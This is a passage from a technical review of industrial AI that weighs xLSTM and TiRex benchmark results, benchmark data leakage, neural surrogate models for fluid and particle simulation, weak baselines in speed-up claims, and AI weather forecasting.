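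### How well xLSTM predicts text

An xLSTM network stacks mLSTM layers, sLSTM layers or both. Pöppel and colleagues trained xLSTMs and competing models on the same 300 billion tokens and compared their perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. At about 1.4 billion parameters, an xLSTM with only mLSTM layers reached 8.89, and one with seven mLSTM layers for every sLSTM layer reached 9.00. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, reached 9.14, and a Llama-style transformer reached 9.44. On six tests of common-sense reasoning and language, the mLSTM version averaged 58.5%, Mamba 58.4% and Llama 57.0%.

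The xLSTM team chose and trained the models they compared xLSTM with. They used version 4 of the recurrent network RWKV, although versions 5 and 6 existed, because they found a workable numerical setting for the newer versions only after the long runs had started. They also hadn't fully tuned xLSTM, so the bias in its favor may not be large. The comparison shows that a recurrent network can keep up with a transformer of the same size. It shows no benefit from sLSTM for language at this scale, since xLSTM predicted slightly better without it.

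Beck, Pöppel and colleagues then dropped sLSTM and trained xLSTM 7B, with mLSTM in all 32 layers, on 2.3 trillion tokens. It averaged 0.260 on a public leaderboard of six tests, ahead of Llama 2 (0.241) but behind Llama 3.1 (0.275) and far behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.379). The team calls this mid-range and blames the training data, which contained less mathematics and code than that of the strongest models. This is plausible, but the closest match in the team's own table, a transformer called DCLM-7B that was trained largely on the same collection of web text, scored 0.282.

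xLSTM 7B does best on speed. On one H100 chip serving one user, it generated text about 50% faster than comparable Mamba models, and its speed didn't depend on how much it had already read. Its fixed memory is a weakness on long texts. After extra training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the model averaged 20% on a set of retrieval and question-answering tasks at 131,000 tokens. This is remarkable for such a small memory, as the team says, but too low to rely on. Llama 3.1 scored highest in that test.

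*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), which Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, is the most thorough comparison of xLSTMs and transformers. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and counted attention operations exactly instead of using the usual 6ND approximation. xLSTMs had lower loss at every compute budget, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

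Their explanation is that xLSTM needs fewer operations to read a sequence, so the same compute can train a larger network. The advantage therefore grows with the length of the training texts. When each design uses its compute optimally, the loss depends on the number of parameters in almost the same way for both. The curves of the different designs also ran roughly parallel in the earlier xLSTM paper. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the old LSTM's curve was flatter than the transformer's. xLSTM seems to have fixed that, which is a real achievement, but a parallel curve only reduces the compute needed by a constant factor and doesn't give the network a new kind of ability.

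The comparison model in all 292 runs was the dense Llama 2 design of 2023. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that they left out mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, and hybrids of attention and recurrence. They also measured only the loss and didn't test what the models could do.

One of their speed results is questionable. According to their conference slides, an xLSTM with 7 billion parameters generates each token faster than a transformer with 160 million once both have processed 16,000 tokens. When a chip serves a single user, its speed usually depends on how much data it has to read per token. For the xLSTM, that is about 14 gigabytes of parameters. For a typical transformer of 160 million parameters, it is roughly 0.3 gigabytes of parameters and 0.6 gigabytes of cache. The transformer should be much faster, so the measurement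 probably reflects inefficient transformer software more than a limit of the transformer design.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

For machines, the most relevant claim about recurrent networks concerns state tracking. Formally, a system has a finite set of states S, a set of possible inputs X and a rule δ that gives the next state:

s_t = δ(s_{t−1}, x_t)

A network of fixed size tracks the state if it can output s_t correctly after a sequence of any length. The simplest example is parity. If a valve switches between open and closed with every pulse and no sensor shows its position, the controller has to keep track of whether the number of pulses so far is even or odd.

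The theory comes mainly from William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. They proved in 2023 that a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can compute, however long the input. This is because it processes all tokens in parallel through the same number of layers, but following a long chain of changes seems to require sequential steps. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, such a transformer cannot keep track of five objects that somebody keeps rearranging. With Jackson Petty, they extended the result to Mamba and similar models in 2024. An LSTM can track the objects because each update may depend on the current state in any way the network has learned.

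Pöppel and colleagues tested small two-layer networks on such problems. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Network | Parity | Arithmetic with remainders | Position on a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| sLSTM only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Original LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| One layer of each new cell | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| mLSTM only | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| Mamba | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
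| Llama (transformer) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The xLSTM cell with memory mixing solves parity, but mLSTM, the cell without it, fails as badly as a transformer. Parity needs a memory that is multiplied by −1 with every pulse so that its sign changes. mLSTM multiplies its memory by a forget gate between 0 and 1, which can only let the memory fade. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that recurrent networks that train in parallel can solve parity if this factor can be negative, so memory mixing is not the only remedy.

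xLSTM 7B consists entirely of mLSTM. The ability to track states therefore belongs to one version of xLSTM, and the speed and the scaling laws belong to another. Hochreiter's general case for xLSTM in industry draws on both, but no large language model from his group has yet combined them.

Pöppel and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that transformers cannot solve parity. Circuits of fixed depth can compute parity, so the theory doesn't rule it out. Llama failed to learn a rule that works for lengths it hadn't seen. A transformer can also get around its limit on sequential steps by writing down each intermediate state as a token. That fits the tests by Sinha and colleagues, where performance on running totals collapsed without intermediate reasoning and held up with it. For a controller, though, writing down every state takes time and fills the cache.

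How much all this matters depends on the machine. Parity resembles the question of which step of a cycle a press is in, or which of several modes a drive has entered. Many hidden quantities are simpler. The heat stored in a motor roughly follows a rule like

heat_t = 0.99 × heat_{t−1} + new heat

which is a memory that fades at a constant rate, exactly what mLSTM and Mamba do well. Hochreiter's river is closer to this second case, because groundwater drains gradually and doesn't flip between two states. His example supports recurrent networks in general more than it supports sLSTM.

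### Mamba and the hybrids

Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba in December 2023, about five months before xLSTM. It updates its memory by

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

where the input determines how much A_t lets the old memory fade and how strongly B_t writes the new item. It is a close relative of mLSTM with a different way of organising the memory, and the performance gap between them is small. On the leaderboard that placed xLSTM 7B at 0.260, Falcon-Mamba-7B scored 0.290, though probably with the help of much more training data.

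Combining recurrence with attention has been more successful commercially. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Roger Waleffe and colleagues in which pure Mamba models lagged significantly behind transformers, but a hybrid overtook the transformers. Zamba2, a hybrid about the same size as xLSTM 7B, scored 0.336. A few attention layers allow the exact retrieval of one detail from far back in the input, which a fixed memory lacks. They also bring back the growing cache, though a smaller one. If one layer in four uses attention, the cache for 131,072 tokens shrinks from 69 gigabytes to 17.

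Several laboratories have adopted such hybrids. Google DeepMind's RecurrentGemma and AI21's Jamba appeared in 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and IBM's Granite 4.0 followed in 2025. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which had built the purely recurrent Falcon-Mamba, added attention in its next design, Falcon-H1. The Chinese company MiniMax used a recurrent form of attention, which needs less computation, in seven of every eight layers of its first large model of 2025. In October that year it returned to full attention with M2, after finding that the recurrent form did worse on multi-step reasoning in large models.

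Hochreiter's prediction has proved half right. Recurrence has returned to language models, which no longer all rely on transformers alone, but it is mostly used to make transformers more efficient. Sensor readings may suit a pure recurrent network better than text does, because a forecaster usually needs only a good summary of how the machine has been behaving, whereas someone searching a maintenance log needs an exact detail, such as a serial number from last March.

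### How TiRex makes a forecast

Hochreiter's group has its strongest industrial results in forecasting. Traditional methods fit a formula to one series of measurements and then extend that series. A forecasting foundation model is a network pre-trained on a great many series from different fields. It can then forecast a new series without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. This appeals to a manufacturer who has just installed a machine and has no past data from it to train a model on.

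Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025) introduced TiRex, which has 35 million parameters and uses sLSTM. *xLSTM-Mixer*, an earlier forecasting network from 2024, also relies on sLSTM alone, because mLSTM lacks the connections that mix its memory. TiRex works in four steps:

1. It rescales the past readings, so that degrees and kilowatts look alike to the network.
2. It cuts them into patches, short stretches of consecutive readings, and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
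3. Its recurrent layers read the patches in order and update their memory.
4. For each future reading it gives several quantiles, such as the value that the reading should stay below nine times out of ten.

Many forecasting models predict one patch at a time and feed each prediction back in as input, so early errors grow. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that TiRex instead treats all future patches as missing values and carries its memory across them. Its developers trained it for this by hiding runs of consecutive patches.

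The quantiles come from an uneven penalty. For the quantile q, a real value x and a forecast x̂, the loss is q(x − x̂) if the forecast was too low and (1 − q)(x̂ − x) if it was too high. With q = 0.9, a forecast that is 10 degrees too low gives a loss of 9, and one that is 10 degrees too high gives a loss of 1. The average loss is lowest when the forecast is a value that the temperature exceeds only 10% of the time. An engineer who wants to avoid overheating can use this forecast directly, whereas a single best guess does not show how likely the temperature is to cross the limit.

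The first TiRex forecasts each series separately and ignores data from other sensors. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) extended it in *TiRex-2* to use covariates, which are other series that help predict the one of interest. Some are known only up to the present, like readings from a second temperature sensor, and others are known in advance, like a production schedule. Good training data of this kind is scarce, so the team made its own by linking unrelated series, for example by letting one influence another after a delay. They used six such methods, and leaving out any one of them worsened the test results by two to three points.

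TiRex-2 reads along the time axis with alternating mLSTM and sLSTM layers and compares the different series with attention. Without this attention, its score on one benchmark drops by 9.7 points. Replacing the mLSTM layers with sLSTM lowers the score by only 0.3 points, although the mixture trains 25% faster. Podest and colleagues don't report a test without sLSTM, which would have shown whether state tracking improves forecasts. On their evidence, attention, which TiRex-2 shares with transformers, contributes far more to its accuracy than the choice between the two recurrent cells.

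### GIFT-Eval, newer rivals and leaked data

GIFT-Eval, a benchmark from Salesforce, tests forecasting models in 97 settings that differ in the data, the interval between readings and how far ahead the model must predict. It is the better known of the two leaderboards on which Hochreiter's slides reported first place for TiRex in 2025. The most common score is MASE, the model's average error divided by that of a naive forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same hour yesterday. A MASE below 1 means the model is more accurate than the naive forecast. A second score, CRPS, measures accuracy across the whole range of predicted quantiles.

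Such a ranking means little if a model was trained on the test data. This happens easily, because pre-training collections and benchmarks draw on the same few public datasets. Auer and colleagues found that 16 of the 97 settings overlapped with their training data and excluded those settings from their zero-shot comparison. They also named overlaps in rival models. For TiRex-2, the team trained a separate version for each benchmark, leaving out the datasets that overlapped with it.

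Their results allow an estimate of how much such an overlap helps. Amazon's transformer, Chronos-2, was trained on GIFT-Eval's training split. No version in this comparison was trained on the test split.

| Model | Trained on GIFT-Eval's training part? | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex-2 | No | 0.697 | 0.478 |
| Chronos-2-Synth | No | 0.720 | 0.496 |
| TiRex-2 | Yes | 0.678 | 0.467 |
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 0.698 | 0.485 |

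Under equal conditions, TiRex-2 has an error about 3% lower than Chronos-2. But training on related data lowers TiRex-2's own error by almost as much, 2.7%, so the zero-shot TiRex-2 and the ordinary Chronos-2 tie on MASE. With margins this small, a ranking is useful for comparing designs only if the models had the same training data. Even after shared datasets are removed, the remaining training data can contain information about the test period. A model trained on the collapse in one country's electricity demand in spring 2020 has an advantage when it forecasts another country's demand for the same weeks.

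The second benchmark, fev-bench, has 100 tasks, 42 of them with covariates that change over time. Its skill score is roughly the percentage by which a model reduces the error of Seasonal Naive, the method that repeats the last season.

| Model | Developer | Skill, all quantiles | Skill, single forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TiRex-2 | JKU and NXAI | 45.5 | 33.7 |
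| TiRex | JKU and NXAI | 42.6 | 30.0 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Google | 42.2 | 30.2 |
| Toto-1.0 | Datadog | 40.8 | 28.2 |
| FlowState | IBM | 39.9 | 27.8 |
| Seasonal Naive | – | 0 | 0 |

Chronos-2 leads here, but TiRex-2 beats it on quantile forecasts in 51% of tasks, with a confidence interval from 41% to 60%, so neither is clearly better. The first TiRex performs as well as TimesFM-2.5 with a much smaller model. Podest and colleagues stress that Chronos-2 uses on average 2.2 times as many parameters as TiRex-2. That average includes many tasks with a single series, for which TiRex-2 switches off more than half of its network. With several sensors, the usual case in a factory, the ratio falls to about 1.4.

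All these figures come from the team that built TiRex-2, but they are easier to trust because they include a benchmark on which TiRex-2 loses. They also show that recurrent and transformer designs now forecast about equally well. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* calls TiRex the only forecasting foundation model with a recurrent design, but FlowState and the small model Reverso are also recurrent.

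The comparison with simple statistical methods is less complete than an engineer would want. Reducing the error of Seasonal Naive by 30% to 45% is useful, but Seasonal Naive is a very weak baseline. The fev-bench comparison also includes the benchmark's own statistical methods, and TiRex-2 beat every competitor except Chronos-2 on at least 65% of the tasks. Simple methods can still forecast a good number of series more accurately, and they run on almost any chip. None of these comparisons tests a foundation model against a formula that a specialist has tuned for years to one furnace, though zero-shot forecasting is most valuable where no such formula exists.

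### What carries over to real machines

GIFT-Eval covers seven fields, including energy, transport, sales and cloud computing, but not manufacturing. Its energy data is the closest to Hochreiter's examples. The benchmarks also score only the forecasts, not what happens when a controller acts on them and changes later readings.

Older LSTMs provide better evidence of practical use. Pöppel and colleagues point to Google's flood warnings, which rely on an LSTM that predicts extreme floods even on rivers without gauges. This is Hochreiter's river example in operation. They also mention the magnetic control of plasma in a fusion reactor, but that case is weaker than it sounds because in DeepMind's 2022 experiment the LSTM only evaluated the controller's decisions during training. The network that steered the plasma was small and had no recurrent memory.

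The tests of TiRex-2 on continuous data streams are the most relevant to machines. On an Nvidia A40 graphics card, TiRex-2 took about 15.5 milliseconds to process each new patch and update the forecast, whether it had already processed 200 readings or a million. Chronos-2, which has to start again from the beginning each time, took 17.8 milliseconds for up to 2,000 readings, 1.67 seconds for 210,000 and 28 seconds for a million. TiRex-2's memory use stayed at about 0.3 gigabytes throughout.

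For short histories, the two are almost equally fast. An A40 draws up to 300 watts, far more than the computer in a drive or a pump. Even the first TiRex, with its parameters compressed to 4 bits each, would take 17.5 megabytes, nearly nine times the storage of the microcontroller in the MLPerf sound test. It could run on a small industrial computer next to the machine but not on the cheapest chips inside it.

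Patches also add a delay, because TiRex-2 updates its memory only after every 32 readings. At 100 readings a second, that takes a third of a second, too long for the jammed motor's 40-millisecond limit. A developer could have the model reprocess a short window after every reading, but a transformer can do that too. A vibration sensor taking 12,000 readings a second, by contrast, fills a patch every 2.7 milliseconds, and the network would fall further and further behind unless something condensed the signal first.

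A fixed memory has a clear advantage only when a forecast needs a very long history, and there is little evidence that forecasts do. Podest and colleagues fed TiRex-2 an artificial series of 32 million steps and found no loss of accuracy. But each value in that series depended on the one just before it and on a second signal supplied with it, so older values were of little use. The test shows that TiRex-2 remains stable, which matters for a machine that runs for months, but it doesn't show long memory. At 2,000 steps, Chronos-2 was more accurate on this series when it could use the second signal. Its accuracy collapsed at 32,000 steps, but only after the team had removed its built-in limit of about 8,000.

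On real data, the TiRex-2 paper reports that the model stayed accurate on ten fev-bench tasks with more than 50,000 steps of history, while other models got worse beyond the lengths they had trained on. The paper acknowledges that giving the other models only the most recent history would narrow the gap, and its experiments suggest that doing so might nearly close it. Cutting TiRex-2's history from 8,000 steps to 2,000 made no measurable difference on fev-bench and raised the error on GIFT-Eval by about 2%.

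The number of sensors may matter more than the length of the history. In another artificial test, the series to be forecast was a noisy sum of 128 others. When both models received all 128, including their future values, TiRex-2's squared error fell by 24% and Chronos-2's by 8%. With 1,024 series, neither improved. On the 12 fev-bench tasks whose covariates are known only up to the present, as most sensor readings are, TiRex-2 scored 43.9 and Chronos-2 42.4. Where future values were known, Chronos-2 scored higher. Twelve tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but they are closer to forecasting for a machine with many sensors than the rest of the benchmark is.

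## Neural networks in place of numerical simulation

TiRex and its rivals need past readings, which do not exist for a car or chemical reactor that nobody has built yet. Engineers simulate such designs instead, because changing a computer model costs much less than building another prototype. They calculate how air will flow around a car body, whether grain will jam in a silo or how far a bracket will bend. But an accurate simulation can take hours or days. Hochreiter's other main example of industrial AI is the surrogate model, a neural network that learns from finished simulations to reproduce their output much faster.

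### Why simulations are slow

Air at driving speed hardly compresses, and its motion follows the Navier-Stokes equations in this form:

∂u/∂t = −u·∇u + μ∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, μ the viscosity and f any outside force. The velocity at a point changes because the flow carries air along, friction evens out differences in velocity, and pressure and outside forces push on the air. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that as much air leaves any small region as enters it.

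No general formula solves these equations for a car. A numerical solver therefore divides the space around the car into a mesh of small cells, stores a velocity and a pressure for each, and calculates what passes between neighbouring cells during a short time step. It then repeats this for the next step. Solvers for solid parts work similarly, with small elements that stretch and push on their neighbours.

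Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by eight. The time step usually has to be halved too, because air should not cross more than about one cell per step, so the amount of computation rises sixteenfold. Engineers don't have enough computing power to use cells small enough for every eddy. The common method that needs the least computation averages over the turbulence, which works badly where the flow breaks away from the body. A hybrid method that needs more computation calculates the larger eddies directly, except close to the surface.

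DrivAerML, a public dataset, contains hybrid simulations of nearly 500 variants of one generic car, each with about 140 million cells. Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AB-UPT* that the dataset cost $1 million to produce, or roughly $2,000 per variant. At their assumed price of $3 an hour for a large server, that is nearly 700 server-hours per variant.

Engineers simulate grain, powder or ore with the discrete element method, which applies Newton's second law to every particle. It treats a contact between two grains as a spring with a damper, so the force grows as they press into each other. Stiff grains collide so briefly that the solver may need time steps of 10 microseconds. At that step size, simulating forty seconds in a container with 250,000 grains takes four million steps and about a trillion updates of single grains.

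### How a surrogate model works

Johannes Brandstetter's group in Linz has built a family of surrogates on one basic design. Alkin, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Physics Transformers*, describe it as three networks, an encoder E, an approximator A and a decoder D. If u₀ is the state at the start, the prediction after n steps is

D(Aⁿ(E(u₀)))

In their main experiment on flowing fluids, it works like this:

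1. The encoder receives the positions of the mesh points and the velocities there. It picks 2,048 points at random, and each gathers information from its neighbours within a fixed radius. Meshes are finest where the flow is complicated, so a random choice puts most of the points where they are needed.
2. A transformer lets these points exchange information and compresses the result into 512 tokens, however many points the mesh had.
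3. The approximator, another transformer, turns the tokens for one moment into the tokens for a second later, and does so again for every further second.
4. The decoder takes any position in the pipe, compares it with the tokens by attention, and returns the velocity there.

The team simulated 10,000 flows through a pipe with one to four obstacles and trained the networks on 8,000 of them to reduce the squared difference between the predicted velocities and the solver's. They also trained the networks to recover the input from the tokens and the tokens from the output, which lets the model take many steps without decoding in between. Much of the model's speed comes from taking longer steps. It needs 100 steps to cover 100 seconds of flow, while the solver needed between 2,000 and 200,000.

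Simulating particles required a different approach. In *NeuralDEM*, Alkin, Kronlachner and colleagues (2024) explain that a network can't place individual grains accurately enough, so small errors in their positions would soon make them overlap. NeuralDEM instead predicts smooth fields that describe what engineers mostly want to know, such as whether a spot is filled, where the material in it came from and how long it will stay.

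In one test, the network learned from 800 simulations of a hopper, a container that empties through a hole at the bottom, with varying slopes and friction. On new cases it predicted the time to empty with an average error of 0.19 seconds, in runs of up to 40 seconds. The solver needs the friction between single grains, which engineers have to find by tedious calibration. The network can instead use friction measured on a sample of the material with a laboratory device. This raised the error to 0.40 seconds, which is reasonable given that it avoids the calibration.

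AB-UPT, the version for cars, handles very large meshes. Attention among all 140 million cells would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ comparisons per layer. AB-UPT selects about 16,000 anchor points on the car's surface and 16,000 in the surrounding air. Only the anchors exchange information with one another, and the model computes the result at every other point from them. With 16,000 anchors, the 140 million cells need about 2 × 10¹² comparisons, nearly 9,000 times fewer, and the software can process them in batches on a single graphics chip.

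Alkin and colleagues measure AB-UPT's error as the size of its difference from the solver's field, divided by the size of the solver's field. On DrivAerML, the error was 3.8% for surface pressure, 5.9% for air velocity and 35% for vorticity, the local spin of the air. Drag depends on forces at the surface, so a carmaker can get a good drag value from a model that is much less accurate for the swirling air in the wake. AB-UPT's predicted drag and lift agreed closely with the solver's.

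AB-UPT can also start directly from a design file, which saves engineers the laborious work of building a mesh. When it does, the pressure error rises only to 4.1%, but the vorticity error more than doubles, to 77%.

Vorticity is the curl of a fluid's velocity, ω = ∇ × u, so its divergence is zero at every point. A network that predicts ω directly breaks this rule. AB-UPT can instead predict u and calculate ω from it, which satisfies the rule by construction and leaves the accuracy about the same. But the rule is a mathematical identity, so satisfying it does not make the model obey physical laws such as conservation of momentum, or even of mass.

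### Where the speed-up figures come from

Hochreiter wrote on his slides from JKU Linz that neural methods are 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than numerical ones. He didn't specify the solver, accuracy or hardware. The papers from Brandstetter's group specify all three, and their run times could explain the range.

| Simulation | Solver | Surrogate on one graphics chip | Surrogate on the solver's own processors |
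|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through a pipe | 2 minutes | 0.3 seconds (400 times faster) | 3 seconds (40 times) |
| Hopper, 250,000 grains | 3 hours | 1.4 seconds (7,700 times) | 41 seconds (260 times) |
| Fluidised bed, 500,000 grains | 6 hours | 11 seconds (2,000 times) | Not reported |

A fluidised bed is a reactor in which air blown in from below keeps the grains moving. The speedups for the two particle simulations fall within Hochreiter's range only when the surrogate runs on a graphics chip and the solver on ordinary processors. On the same hardware, the advantage shrinks by a factor of 10 for the pipe and 30 for the hopper. The hopper surrogate's time of 1.4 seconds also depends on computing fewer output points. With all 250,000, it took 8 seconds on the graphics chip, which is still 1,350 times faster than the solver.

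The hopper is also an easy case because its contents move so slowly and regularly that the time, the slope and two friction values determine the whole state. NeuralDEM therefore learns a function of these four numbers from 800 examples instead of advancing the hopper step by step. Interpolating between stored simulations would be a natural alternative for such a task.

The fluidised bed is a harder test because tiny differences at the start lead to quite different bubbles later. Alkin and colleagues could therefore compare only averages over time, which matched well. The network remained stable for 28 simulated seconds after training on 3-second sequences, and it kept the total mass almost constant. The researchers acknowledge that their test cases are smaller and simpler than real industrial processes. An industrial reactor contains several orders of magnitude more grains.

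The claim about size is weaker than the one about speed. Hochreiter's slides put the limit of numerical methods at 1 million mesh points or particles and that of neural methods at 100 million. The 1 million limit is roughly fair for particles, since simulations of real processes typically use several hundred thousand grains and sometimes a few million. But NeuralDEM stopped at 500,000 particles, well short of 100 million. The 1 million limit is wrong for meshes, because AB-UPT was trained on data from a numerical solver that had already handled 140 million cells. AB-UPT itself calculates the physics at only about 32,000 anchors and reads out the rest, which is a clever way to save computation but not the same as calculating the physics in every cell.

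None of these speed-ups includes the cost of the training data. Suppose that an engineer wants n simulations, that training requires N solver runs, and that the surrogate is then r times faster than the solver. Leaving out the cost of training the network, the overall speed-up is

n / (N + n/r)

For the cars, the solver takes nearly 700 server-hours and the surrogate perhaps ten seconds, so r is about 240,000. With N at about 480, a carmaker who examines 5,000 shapes finishes roughly ten times sooner than with the solver alone, but one who examines 300 would do better without the surrogate. Training adds almost nothing to the cost. *CarBench* (2025), a benchmark of car surrogates, reports that AB-UPT trained in about six hours on one H100 chip. At $2 an hour, that is about $12, compared with $1 million for the data. For the pipe, training took 450 hours on an older chip and was a substantial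 part of the cost.

A carmaker could avoid most of the expense by using public data, but DrivAerML covers only variants of one body shape. *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (2025) applies the model to two more datasets, one of SUVs and one of aircraft at different speeds and angles of attack. The researchers trained the model on those datasets too, so someone still had to pay for the simulations that produced them.

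### The problem of weak baselines

Brandstetter's group, like many others, compares a fast network with a slow solver. For *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), the Princeton physicists McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article that used machine learning to solve an equation from fluid mechanics or a related field and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method.

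They then checked whether each article compared the network with a solver at equal accuracy or equal run time, and whether that solver was efficient for the particular equation. The first condition matters because a solver can also give a rougher answer sooner. Doubling the cell width makes a three-dimensional solver 16 times faster, so cells four times as wide make it 256 times faster. If the result is still as accurate as the network's, a thousandfold speed-up shrinks to about fourfold. Of the 76 articles, 60 failed at least one condition, 2 were doubtful and 14 passed. Those that passed tended to report smaller gains.

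McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers. The solver now beat the network in seven of them. One well-known speed-up fell from 1,000 times to 7, and in another comparison the network went from 80 times faster to slightly slower. One of the ten came from an earlier paper by Brandstetter. Its network was supposed to be much faster than the solver, but it was about 1,000 times slower than a better solver.

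The review also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. Of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform ordinary solvers, 80% mentioned speed or the computation required in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim compared them with 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know are slower than ordinary solvers for this kind of problem. Only 8% of those abstracts mentioned speed.

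The review doesn't cover the Linz surrogates. It includes work only up to April 2023 and excludes flows of gas with particles, the usual approximations for turbulence, and weather. The equations it covers are often simple, in one or two dimensions, and have very efficient solvers. Simulating a whole car is much harder, so a surrogate has more room to improve on conventional solvers there.

The same two conditions still apply, and NeuralDEM meets neither. Engineers often merge many small grains into larger parcels, which speeds up the simulation with an acceptable loss of accuracy, and solvers that run on graphics chips are significantly faster than the one in the comparison. Alkin and colleagues mention both options but do not time NeuralDEM against either. For cars, the obvious alternative to AB-UPT is the method that averages over turbulence, which takes little computation. A fair test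 would compare drag values from both with wind-tunnel measurements, using the same total computation. *CarBench* re-ran AB-UPT's evaluation and confirmed its reported accuracy, but it ranks neural surrogates only against one another.

A surrogate that accurately reproduces a solver also reproduces the solver's errors. If the solver's simulations underestimate drag by 3%, a surrogate trained on them will learn to do the same.

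### Weather forecasting, the best-tested case

Weather forecasting largely avoids these problems. Forecasters can compare every prediction with what happened, and neural networks have to beat physical models developed over decades.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into regular operation in February 2025. That July it added an ensemble version, which produces a set of around fifty forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the outlook is. ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20% more accurate than its physical model on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

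This is a much stronger result than a speed-up alone, because the faster method is also more accurate on many measures. AIFS uses a coarser grid, with points about 30 kilometres apart instead of 9. A physical model on that grid would need perhaps 35 times less computation than on the finer one, but it would also be less accurate. The effort of producing the training data also matters little here, because ECMWF had already made the data, a reconstruction of past weather, for other purposes, and the trained model runs several times a day.

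AIFS still depends on ECMWF's physical model, which runs alongside it. ECMWF produced that reconstruction by combining observations with the physical model, and it does the same to work out the current state of the atmosphere, from which AIFS starts.

The AI models' main weakness is extreme weather, partly because developers usually train them to minimise squared error, which rewards blurring the possible outcomes into an average. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the model forecasts a moderate wind in both. The ensemble version of AIFS reduces this blurring because ECMWF trained it with a form of CRPS, the score also used to rate TiRex's range of forecasts.

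AI weather models often outperform physical models in ordinary conditions, but they can still forecast poorly the kinds of events missing from their training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ECMWF's physical model with several leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and the physical model was more accurate. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the margin. In another 2025 study, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data, and it then forecast such storms as much weaker than they were. The forecasts were better when the training data included strong cyclones from a different ocean.

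This result matters to engineers because a designer looking for a better car deliberately moves away from existing shapes. NeuralDEM gave reasonable predictions when its developers withheld a 20-degree range of slopes and friction angles from training, but they say it works best within the range of its training data. A sensible approach is to use the surrogate to search thousands of designs, then run the solver on the best few. This saves most of the work and reveals the surrogate's mistakes before anyone builds anything.

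Outside weather forecasting, the clearest sign of industrial interest is a takeover. According to Industriemagazin's *Mistral AI*, the French language-model company Mistral took over Emmi AI, Brandstetter's company in Linz and the developer of AB-UPT, in 2026. The takeover shows that a large AI company expects industrial customers to pay for simulation. It doesn't show how many solver runs or wind-tunnel hours a manufacturer has saved, and the published tests of AB-UPT use public datasets.

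### Transformers again

Hochreiter presents simulation as a field where new methods will take AI beyond scaling. But UPT, NeuralDEM, AB-UPT and the core of AIFS consist mainly of transformer layers. The Linz surrogates don't use the recurrent networks he recommends for machines.

The development of AB-UPT illustrates how well the standard design works. The team started from UPT, which had a vorticity error of 37% on a dataset of simplified car bodies. Enlarging the decoder reduced the error to 15%. Replacing the whole model with what they call a plain transformer reduced it to 6.8%, and all their later refinements lowered it only to 6.5%. The refinements mattered more for speed, cutting the time for a full prediction from 163 seconds to 1.5. On DrivAerML, the plain transformer also had a lower pressure error than all seven earlier surrogates in the comparison, including several designed for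 physical simulation.

UPT is even meant to reduce the variety of networks. Alkin and colleagues object that researchers use one kind of network for particles and another for meshes, so they built UPT to handle both. They point out that the methods for training very large language models would work for it too. Hintze reports in *Neue MIT-KI simuliert die physikalische Realität* that WorldParticle, a project from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, similarly simulates many different substances with a single system. If such models succeed, they will replace a collection of specialised surrogates, contrary to the growing diversity that Hochreiter predicts.

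These surrogates are still tiny compared with language models, and the obstacle to making them bigger is a lack of data. With only 400 training simulations, larger versions of AB-UPT eventually began to memorise them. Adding anchors also helped less and less. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 reduced the error on new cars by 8%, going from 32,000 to 64,000 reduced it by only 2%, and at 131,000 the error rose again. More simulations clearly helped, but each costs about $2,000. Developers of language models could collect trillions of tokens of existing text, whereas someone has to compute every new flow around a car.

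Simulation therefore supports part of Hochreiter's fourth premise. Surrogates do a job that chatbots cannot, and making a transformer work on a mesh of 140 million cells required new methods. But surrogates apply the transformer, the main design behind the scale-up, to a new task, and their developers want to scale them further once they can afford the data.

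## Specialised methods or general models

In his conclusion, Hochreiter predicts that industrial use will increase the number of methods in AI and that the field will overcome Sutton's bitter lesson. The first prediction could come true without the second, because the lesson is about how much human knowledge researchers should build into a method, not how many methods will succeed.

### What Sutton's lesson claims

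In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that the available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers improve their systems by adding what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and before long the best results come from methods that can use far more of it. The two methods he names are search, which tries many possibilities, and learning.

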